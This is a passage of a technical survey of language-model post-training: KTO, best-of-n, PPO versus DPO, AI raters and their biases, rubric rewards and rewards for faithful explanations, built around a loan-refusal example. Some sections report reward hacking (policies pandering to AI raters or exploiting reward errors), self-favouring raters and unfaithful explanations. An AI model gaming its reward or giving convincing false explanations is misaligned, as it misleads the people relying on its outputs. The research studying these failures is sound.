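Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a single response labelled good or bad, whereas DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. It is named after two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO computes the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), as DPO does, and compares it with an estimate of the policy's average drift from the reference model. The loss falls when the log-ratio rises above this estimate for a good response or drops below it for a bad one. The effect levels off in both directions, so a response already far on the correct side of the estimate has little further influence. Developers can weight the two labels differently if one is much more common.

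A bank could collect such labels with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each explanation. But an applicant who has just been refused a loan might give a thumbs-down to any explanation, so the label mixes her view of the explanation with her view of the decision. Asking her to compare two explanations avoids this problem because both explain the same refusal.

KTO's results have been close to DPO's. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. KTO scored 51.2% to DPO's 49.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 80.2% to DPO's 83.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

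### Best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and simply returns the highest-scoring of n responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting probabilities. The chance of returning y is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the loan example, the method returns A only if all n samples are A, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. It returns C unless all n samples are A or B, which gives 1 − 0.8ⁿ. With four samples, C appears 59% of the time, and with 16 it appears 97% of the time.

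Researchers long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model. For n = 16, this gives 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. The true divergence in the loan example is 1.47 nats. It can never exceed 1.61 nats, the divergence of a model that always writes C, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when each response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include a repeat. This is common for long texts, but less so for a one-sentence reason for a refusal.

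Best-of-n takes more compute when the model is used, because it generates n responses to every user's request. However, it is simple and has no optimiser that could fail. It is also a serious competitor to reinforcement learning. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it achieved better trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence.

### What each method needs

| Method | New samples in training | Reward model | Human labels | Main cost | Usual faults |
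|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Pairs, to train the reward model | Sampling, plus a value model | Sensitive to settings; exploits errors in the reward |
| GRPO | Yes, a group per prompt | Yes, or an automatic check | Pairs, or none with a check | Sampling several responses per prompt | Noisier updates; no signal from tied groups; length bias |
| DPO | No | No | Pairs | Low | Can favour responses absent from the pairs; exploits length |
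| KTO | No | No | Single good or bad labels | Low | Labels mix the response with the case |
| Best-of-n | No training | Yes | Pairs, to train the reward model | n responses per request | Exploits errors in the reward as n grows |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much as training with the direct methods. One benefit of the extra cost is wider coverage. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a separate reward model lets training continue on material that no person has labelled. A bank with 5,000 labelled pairs and a million old applications could run PPO on all the applications, whereas standard DPO would learn only from the pairs. The extra applications help only if the reward model scores them correctly.

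### PPO against DPO

The early evidence favoured DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. The comparison on dialogue was weaker because the researchers used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, after failing to find a setting at which a PPO model trained by others beat its base model.

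Xu and colleagues suspected that poor tuning explained PPO's weak academic results. They started from a basic version and added three changes in turn. The first rescales the advantages within each batch. The second raises the batch size well above the original 64. The third lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, so that the KL penalty doesn't tie the policy to an outdated starting point.

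| Version | Dialogue reward | Introductory coding problems solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The basic version of PPO seems to work well on dialogue, where all three changes together add only 0.012. On coding problems, training with it removes more than half of the starting model's ability. A researcher who tested PPO only on dialogue would have missed this failure.

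With all three changes, PPO beat DPO in all of Xu and colleagues' tests. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. On difficult programming contests, PPO solved 22.4% of problems, the SFT model 15.2%, and DPO none. The contest result is less informative than it looks, because DPO's output included many meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that the run had broken down. PPO's reward in the coding tasks also came from running the programs on test cases rather than from a reward model that could be wrong, and explanations have no equivalent test.

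DPO also needed tuning, mostly of its data. In a safety experiment, Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on preference pairs unlike its earlier training data, and only 55.4% of its responses were safe. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the same dataset, the figure rose to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, with a reward model choosing the preferred ones, raised it to 99.9%. With PPO, 99.5% of responses were safe, and the model was much more helpful.

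Later work has made the choice between PPO and DPO look less important. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a finding from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that better preference data improved results by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%. It recommends PPO when the preference pairs cover few of the possible responses, and DPO when they are varied and of high quality. Newer comparisons tend to use GRPO instead of PPO, and DPO sometimes does better. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the success rate was 0.21 with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO, a difference of only nine unsolved instructions.

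The ranking of training algorithms can reverse with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared eight algorithms, not including PPO, by training models of four sizes on GSM8K under matched conditions.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant | 58.0% | Not run |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

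SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides by response length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default for most practitioners, which would have suited the larger model here but not the smaller one. Part of the reversal comes from formatting, since GSM8K scoring rejects correct answers in the wrong format and the larger model trained with SimPO formatted its answers unusually well. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the five methods tested at the smaller size scored within 0.54 points of one another.

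A fair comparison of DPO and GRPO has to hold more than the training data equal. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave both methods about 1,200 examples and used the same settings for models of four sizes, but acknowledges that those settings may not suit every size. The same number of examples also doesn't give both methods quite the same information, because DPO trains on one fixed pair of responses per prompt, while GRPO has the model write several new responses and scores each one.

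In a study of explanations, every baseline needs the same SFT model and preference data, and each method with a β needs its own search over it. PPO also needs rescaled advantages and a test of larger batches. Reporting the KL divergence alongside the results would show whether one method won simply by moving further from the SFT model. Running best-of-n with the reward model that PPO uses would help separate training problems from reward problems. If PPO produces poor explanations and best-of-16 produces good ones, the training run needs more work. If both produce C, the fault lies in the reward, and better tuning would only make PPO produce C more reliably.

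## Replacing human raters with AI raters

In RLAIF, a language model makes some or all of the judgements that people make in RLHF, and the rest of the training process can stay the same. A 2022 paper from Anthropic and a 2023 paper from Google established the method.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Their earlier assistant had learned from human labels to dodge sensitive questions, and they wanted the new one to explain its refusals. To replace the labels, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

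In the first stage, Bai and colleagues gave an assistant trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They told it to criticise its answer under a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers together with ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful anyway, so this kind of training can improve a model's answers even when the reasons it gives for changing them are wrong. For the largest models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference.

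In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model read both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and picked the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues mixed these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the comparisons in the first RLAIF system. They trained one reward model on the mixture and then trained the policy against it.

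Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The test was somewhat unfair to the assistant trained on human labels, because it used a different standard of harmlessness from the one behind those labels. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its refusal to an evasive one. The human labels came from earlier workers, who simply picked the more harmless answer and probably rewarded evasion.

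Some policies also learned to add stock reassurance to their answers when trained for too long. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn more generally that a policy trained on AI feedback inherits the AI rater's blind spots and can learn to pander to it.

### Turning a comparison into a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model can label preferences. The prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and the two responses. It ends by asking for the preferred response, so the next token should be "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues take the model's probabilities for both tokens and rescale them to add up to 1, which keeps more information than recording only the choice.

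Suppose an AI rater compares explanations A and C of the refused loan, with C listed first. It gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Rescaling the first two probabilities to sum to 1 gives C 0.80 and A 0.20. The researchers then swap the order of the explanations and ask again.

| Order shown | Probability for A | Probability for C |
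|---|---|---|
| C first | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A first | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The rater picks whichever explanation comes first, so the winner under a single order would depend on how the researchers happened to list them. The average is a *soft label*: 0.60 for C and 0.40 for A. A hard label would record only that C won. With the soft label, the reward model's loss for this pair is

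−0.6 log σ(r_C − r_A) − 0.4 log σ(r_A − r_C)

which is smallest when C scores 0.41 above A. With a hard label, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. The 0.60 expresses one model's uncertainty, so it doesn't mean that 60% of applicants would prefer C.

Averaging works well for a mild position bias but less well for a severe one. A second rater might favour C just as strongly in log-odds but have a much stronger bias towards the first position. It could give C 0.99 when C comes first and 0.03 when C comes second. The average is 0.51, which gives the reward model almost no preference to learn from. Lee and colleagues' smallest rater chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for their largest.

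Both teams also tried having the AI rater reason in writing before choosing. With basic instructions, this raised Lee and colleagues' agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. But written reasoning creates a problem for soft labels, because once the rater has named a winner, it gives that option a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues got their best results by restricting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without written reasoning, unadjusted soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

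### Human and AI labels compared

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it did not directly test whether AI labels could replace human ones. Lee and colleagues trained policies on each kind of label for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The AI rater was the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the policies were fine-tuned from the smallest. Human evaluators judged the results.

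| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the SFT model's. The RLAIF and RLHF policies both wrote longer summaries than the SFT model. An adjustment for length, which Lee and colleagues call imperfect, lowered their summary win rates against the SFT model to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF. This removed more than half of each method's lead, but the two methods stayed close.

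The tie is a little surprising, because the AI labels produced a worse reward model. It predicted human preferences between summaries with 74.2% accuracy, against 79.3% for the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues report that their AI rater matched human labels 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. But they tested the AI rater only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident. Those pairs were probably easier, so the AI rater looks better in this comparison than it should.

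Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were much cheaper than human labels, at $0.06 per pair compared with $0.67. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and includes prompting the model with each pair in both orders. At those rates, labeling 64,832 comparisons, the size of Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, would cost about $3,900 with AI instead of $43,000 with human raters. The estimate excludes the cost of training human raters and the higher pay of experts. Combining both kinds of label did not help. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

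Parity on summaries may not carry over to explanations, because neither an AI rater nor a human rater can tell from the application why the loan model refused it. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

### Four arrangements under one name

RLAIF is loosely defined. In *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), AI feedback can complement or replace human feedback. A 2026 statistical survey, titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* like the book cited earlier, includes both AI preferences between pairs of responses and AI scores for single responses. Together, these definitions cover at least four arrangements.

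The classic one, used by both founding papers, has an AI rater label pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from the labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried *direct scoring*, which uses no reward model. During training, they prompted the AI rater to score each new response from 1 to 10, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater gave each. If the rater gives explanation C a 7 with probability 0.2, an 8 with probability 0.5 and a 9 with probability 0.3, the average is 8.1. They then rescaled the average to lie between −1 and 1. Direct scoring avoids the loss of accuracy that a reward model suffers as the policy drifts, but it requires calling the AI rater for every response during training.

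A language model can also write the pairs itself, as o1-mini did in Yang and colleagues' explanation experiments. Those pairs needed no rater to label them, because an explanation counted as preferred if o1-mini had written it from the true decision.

Finally, researchers can download a reward model that others trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. The terms RLAIF and RLHF are each only partly accurate for training with such a model.

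| Arrangement | Who writes the responses | Who judges them | What a new method beats if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels pairs | Usually the starting policy | The AI rater, before training | A reward model's imitation of the AI rater |
| AI scores directly | The policy in training | The AI rater, throughout training | The AI rater's own scores |
| AI writes the pairs | Another language model | No one | Training on synthetic examples |
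| Off-the-shelf reward model | The policy in training | People and models, at some earlier time | That particular reward model |

A paper that reports an "RLAIF baseline" needs to specify whether it used direct scoring or a reward model, because a new method could easily beat one and lose to the other. When both used an AI rater of the same size, human evaluators preferred direct scoring to the reward-model version 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

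The paper should also name the AI rater and give its prompt. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% with the largest PaLM 2 model to 62.7% with the smallest. They also trained two policies on labels from the same rater under different prompts. In 59% of comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on labels from the prompt that gave detailed instructions and asked for reasoning, although those labels agreed with human ones only 1.9 percentage points more often. More elaborate prompts are not always better, since adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

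### Order, length and formatting

Position bias is still common in newer models, but its size varies widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as raters, including the frontier models of April 2026. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of one position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Asking a rater the same question again doesn't expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B was among the most biased raters and also among the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

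An AI rater that shows little position bias on one task may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, which used chatbot answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs of summaries, and it chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs, compared with 68 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Researchers who want an AI rater for explanations therefore need to run the swap test on explanations.

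Results on whether AI raters prefer longer responses seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a response's extra length and the verdict, at most 0.0103 for any rater. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) similarly reports that the longer response won 53.7% of the time. But in *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired answers with versions expanded to about 2.8 times the length, which an unbiased rater should have called ties. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12. Soumik's test is a better measure of the effect of padding, because ordinary pairs differ in content as well as length.

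Formatting had a larger effect in the same study. When two answers had identical content, four of the five raters favoured the version with headings and lists over the one in plain prose, by margins of 40 to 76 points. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. An AI rater might therefore prefer explanation B to explanation A just because B is formatted as a list.

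Soumik also tested remedies on 400 pairs of chatbot answers with human labels. The most successful one had the model reason step by step and score the answers on five criteria, ran each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. It raised agreement with the human labels by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not significant. Some of the improvement may come from recording more ties, since the human labels include ties.

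### Raters that favour related models

AI raters can also favour text from particular models, including their own. *UDA* (2025) compared raters' verdicts on their own answers with other raters' verdicts on the same answers. On one benchmark, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models judged their own answers less favourably than other raters did.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a less obvious form of favouritism: AI raters can favour models trained on the raters' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small "student" model was fine-tuned on each set of answers. The three models then rated the students. For each pair of raters, the study measured how far each rater's win rate for its own student exceeded the pair's average win rate for that student. With Mistral 7B as the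 student, the excess averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

The effect weakened as the rater became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data. The leakage score was 8.9% when the two were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when the rater came from an older series. The raters could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do this identified the student 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style reduced one pair's leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for much of the leakage.

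Leakage was only 5.2% when Li and colleagues trained with DPO. They attribute this to pairwise training, but another possible reason is that the models only labelled pairs of existing responses in the DPO runs, whereas they wrote the training text in the SFT runs. If writing the text increases leakage, a baseline trained on AI-written pairs would be at greater risk than one trained on AI labels.

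This is a serious problem when comparing training methods. If GPT-4o writes the training explanations for one method and also judges the final test, that method may win because its explanations sound like GPT-4o. Using a rater from an unrelated model family, or a panel of people, makes the final test more trustworthy. In a test on human-labelled pairs, correcting the rater's scores with a held-out set of examples reduced Li and colleagues' measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing only the prompt left it at 18.3.

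### Agreement with experts

Studies often report how frequently an AI rater matches a human label, but two raters who guess will also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels on Norman and colleagues' chatbot answers, but its κ was only 0.51. Part of that drop probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% figure leaves out.

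Matching people's preferences is also a different skill from spotting the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 raters on the chatbot answers but 20th on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels mark objective correctness.

AI raters seem to agree best with experts on narrow questions. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote lists of criteria for answers to professional questions, and AI raters marked whether an answer met each one. Agreement between AI raters and experts, measured by κ, was between 0.54 and 0.61, about the same as the 0.59 between two experts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used AI raters to score explanations of circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular computation. AI and human scores agreed closely on task accuracy (κ = 0.86), but less on whether the proposed plan for validating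 an explanation was sound (κ = 0.48). The human annotators also agreed less with one another on that question.

AI raters do worse on broader judgements. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked AI raters whether extracted passages were enough to explain the outcomes of human rights cases. Most reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, even after seeing examples of the expert's judgements, but the estimates are unreliable because they rest on only 30 documents. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its AI rater of research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while experts matched one another 58% of the time, though this study was also small, with only ten pairs of reports.

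Using several AI raters is a common remedy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families tracked human ratings better than one large model. The circuit study used two AI raters and kept the lower score, so an explanation scored highly only if both raters scored it highly. Asking one rater several times may reduce agreement with humans. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 lines of reasoning from the same rater and averaged the results, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

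Panels can't remove errors that their members share. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had 12 models compare replies to hateful posts. OLMo 2 32B agreed with the experts more than any other model did, but it had an average κ of only 0.11 with them and 0.39 with the other models. Agreement among AI raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A whole panel asked about the refused loan might choose C because every member has learned that banks refuse people with low incomes.

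### Rubric rewards

A *rubric reward* breaks one broad judgement into narrower ones. Developers list the criteria for a good response, an AI rater marks each response against the list, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a more recent use of AI feedback that extends reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The simplest version is a checklist, where the rater answers yes or no for each item.

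A bank's checklist might give one point for naming a specific factor, one for avoiding technical terms and one for naming the factor that decided the case. A and C both earn the first two points, and B earns only the first. The third point depends on the information in the AI rater's prompt. If the prompt contains only the application and the refusal, the rater may guess that income decided the case, which would give C the highest score, with three points. If the developers rerun the loan model with a different postcode and add the result to the prompt, A gets three points, and B and C get two each.

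Unlike a single question about which explanation is "better", the rubric shows which judgement needs extra evidence. Developers can also change the weight of accuracy without collecting new labels. With equal weights, B's true explanation only ties with C's false one. Doubling the points for the third item would put B ahead, provided the rater has the result of the rerun. The agreement figures from PRBench are encouraging for rubrics, but they come from grading finished answers. They do not show how reliable the same rubric would be as a reward, when a policy is being trained to score well on it.

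## Rewards designed for explanations

A rubric breaks a judgement into parts, but each part is still an opinion about the text. Several research groups have instead rewarded an explanation's effect on its reader, such as whether the reader correctly answers a question or predicts the model's next decision. Others reward a model for disclosing a hidden influence on its answer, or for letting a third party infer a decision the explainer never saw. Under most of these rewards, C no longer wins just by being convincing, though it can still do surprisingly well.

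### Helping readers answer correctly

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's written explanation, or *rationale*, helps non-experts solve a task. Five people answered a question, read the rationale and answered again. The rationale counted as useful if the majority was wrong before reading it and right afterwards, not useful if the majority was wrong afterwards, and "unsure" if the majority was right both times.

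On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, 17.8% of the rationales from three language models were useful, 35.0% were not useful and 47.2% were classed as unsure. A rationale can count as useful only when readers start out wrong, which keeps the 17.8% low. For GPT-3, the best of the three, 20.3% of rationales were useful and 25.8% were not. Readers therefore started with a wrong answer on at most 46.1% of the questions, and the rationale led them to correct at least 44% of those answers.

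The usual automatic measures barely predicted whether a rationale was useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, usefulness had an association of 0.035 with the model's accuracy and 0.041 with similarity to a human-written rationale. The most accurate model, T5-Large, wrote the fewest useful rationales.

Asking five people about every sample would be far too slow for training, so Joshi and colleagues built a proxy called GEN-U. They had noticed that useful rationales also help people with related questions, such as a paraphrase, a version with the opposite answer, or a new question that needs similar reasoning. GEN-U replaces the people with two small language models. One answers the related questions alone and the other answers them with the rationale. Each related question then gets a score:

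- 1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it
- 0 if it is right both ways
- −1 if it is wrong with the rationale

The most common score becomes the reward. Training T5-Large on this reward raised the share of useful rationales from 15.1% to 17.0% and cut the share that were not useful from 44.1% to 40.2%, while the model's accuracy fell by two points. With about 458 test questions, the increase in useful rationales is roughly nine, which could easily be chance. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy's association with human usefulness is still low at 0.227, though much better than that of the older measures.

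A useful rationale does not have to be true. One example in the paper says that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and that Al Capone was born in 1888. Readers correctly concluded that Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The measure also compares readers' answers with the correct answer, not the model's. If a model gets a question wrong and faithfully explains its reasoning, readers who believe the explanation will get the question wrong too, and the rationale will count as not useful.

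### Rewarding several properties at once

In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tried to get a small model to write rationales that are good in several respects. Their method, MaRio, is to first train T5-Large to imitate rationales from GPT-3, then train it further with four rewards.

| Property | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | A score from 0 to 1 from Vera, a separate model that judges whether statements make sense |
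| Consistency | P(correct answer, given question and rationale) − P(correct answer, given question alone) |
| Diversity | The share of two-word sequences that are distinct, times the same share for three-word and four-word sequences |
| Correctness | 1 if the model's answer is right, otherwise 0 |

The diversity reward penalises repetition. Ignoring punctuation, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat" has 6 distinct two-word sequences out of 11, 6 distinct three-word sequences out of 10 and 6 distinct four-word sequences out of 9, so its score is 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22.

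The simplest way to combine rewards is to multiply them, but this loses information. A rationale with a plausibility of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.1 has a product of 0.09, the same as one with 0.3 for both. MaRio keeps the properties separate by extending an algorithm called Quark, which Joshi and colleagues also used. Quark samples text from the model, sorts it into bins by reward, and gives each sample a control token marking its bin. The model learns what text goes with each token, and developers later get the best text by supplying the top bin's token. MaRio gives every sample one token per property. One version uses all the tokens from the start, and another introduces the properties one at a time. The second version did best on StrategyQA.

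| Training | Accuracy | Plausibility | Diversity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 0.33 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Product of rewards | 62.0% | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| MaRio | 65.1% | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

MaRio's advantage over the product was less clear on other datasets. On QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physical relations, the product reached a consistency of 0.21, and neither version of MaRio got above 0.20.

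Human judges strongly preferred MaRio's rationales to the SFT model's. For 83% of StrategyQA questions, most judges chose only the MaRio rationale, and the figure was 67% on the dataset where MaRio's lead was smallest. These results show that people liked the effect of training on the rewards. They don't show that keeping the rewards separate made the difference, because the comparison left out the product baseline.

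On OpenBookQA, another question set, Ramnath and colleagues compared MaRio with a model trained only on its own samples with correct answers. The two models' averages over the four measures were nearly tied, at 68.6 and 68.5. Yet people preferred MaRio's rationales for 70% of the questions and the other model's for 23%, apparently because of something that the four rewards don't measure.

Adding more rewards doesn't necessarily fill such gaps. When Ramnath and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy, as judged by a larger language model, T5-Large learned to repeat safe facts, including the line about the snow leopard. They added the diversity reward to stop this, but the model then began to leave its rationales incomplete.

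None of the four rewards depends on why the model gave its answer. Plausibility concerns the world, and consistency concerns the correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer. Explanation C could score well on all four rewards if the bank's records list refusal as the correct decision, because it sounds sensible, avoids repetition and supports the refusal.

### Supporting the model's own answer

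Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, compare the explanation with the model's own prediction. They assume that a faithful explanation cannot support an answer and its opposite equally well. In their example, GPT-4 has to explain why a hotel review is genuine and then why the same review is fake, and both times it cites the review's very positive language.

Their measure uses the statistical idea of *weight of evidence*. For a question with two possible answers, let p be the probability that the model gives its own answer when it sees only the question, and p′ the probability when it also sees the explanation:

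score = log( p′ / (1 − p′) ) − log( p / (1 − p) )

The first term gives the log-odds of the answer after the model reads the explanation, and the second gives them before. Suppose the loan model puts the probability of refusal at 0.8. If an explanation raises this to 0.9, the score is log 9 − log 4 = 0.81. If it lowers the probability to 0.6, the score is −0.98. By Bayes' rule, the score also measures how much more likely the explanation is under one answer than under the other, so an explanation that fits both equally well scores zero. Zhao and Daumé use the version above because the probability of a whole text is harder to estimate and depends on its length.

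Zhao and Daumé treat explanations that score above 2 as consistent and those that score below 0 as inconsistent. On two sets of genuine and fake reviews, 61.7% of the explanations from Yi-1.5 scored below 0, as did 75.4% of those from Llama 2 and 85.6% of those from Mistral. Part of this may come from the way the scores are measured. Zhao and Daumé had fine-tuned the models to classify reviews without any accompanying analysis, so a model could become less certain simply because the prompt now contains text that it never saw in training. That would lower the score of a good explanation too. The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Rank correlations between scores from different wordings ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, which Zhao and Daumé describe as relatively robust.

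To train on the measure without raters, they sampled 80 explanations for each review and ranked them by score. They then paired explanations from the top of the ranking with explanations from the bottom and ran DPO on the pairs.

| Average score | SFT, hotels | DPO, hotels | SFT, products | DPO, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | −4.4 | −1.8 |
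| Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 0.1 |

Zhao and Daumé report these gains as improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are hard to interpret when the starting average can be negative or close to zero. The 43.1% is Mistral's rise from −6.5 to −3.7, and the 292.3% is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1. After training, three of the six averages were still below zero and only two were above 2. One cause is that DPO trained the models on their own samples, and even the best of Mistral's samples for each hotel review averaged −2.1.

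They then checked whether greater consistency brought greater faithfulness. A "student" model was trained on 10 or 20 of the classifier's predictions and their explanations, and then had to predict the classifier's outputs on new reviews without seeing any explanations. If the explanations reveal how the classifier works, they should help the student imitate it. Students trained with explanations from the DPO models scored higher than those trained with explanations from the SFT models in all six cases, by 1.5 to 9.7 points of F1, a measure of accuracy, with the largest gain from 75.5 to 85.2. The result is encouraging because DPO training did not use this test, but the test measures a whole set of explanations and can't show which individual ones are faithful.

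Consistency alone would not show that explanation C is false. A loan model given the explanation "the income is too low" may well become more confident in refusing, even though income did not decide the case. Explanation A, which is true, might score close to zero because the model had already taken the postcode into account. A reward based on this measure could therefore favour C over A.

### Predicting the model's next decision

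*Do Models Explain Themselves?* defines two measures of simulatability. Language models write new cases as variations on the original question, and both measures exclude cases about which the explanation implies nothing. *Simulation precision* is the share of the remaining cases in which the observer's prediction matches the model's real output. *Simulation generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between those cases, so it is higher when an explanation applies to a wider variety of cases.

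Here are four variations on the refused application. Suppose a somewhat higher income alone would not have changed the decision.

| New application | Loan model | Reader of A expects | Reader of C expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same income, favoured postcode | Approves | Approval | Refusal |
| Higher income, same postcode | Refuses | Refusal | Approval |
| Higher income, favoured postcode | Approves | Approval | Approval |
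| Same income and postcode, different first name | Refuses | Refusal | Refusal |

A has a precision of 1 and C has a precision of 0.5. But if the test contained only the last two applications, C would also score 1. The test separates the two explanations only when it includes applications where income and postcode predict different outcomes.

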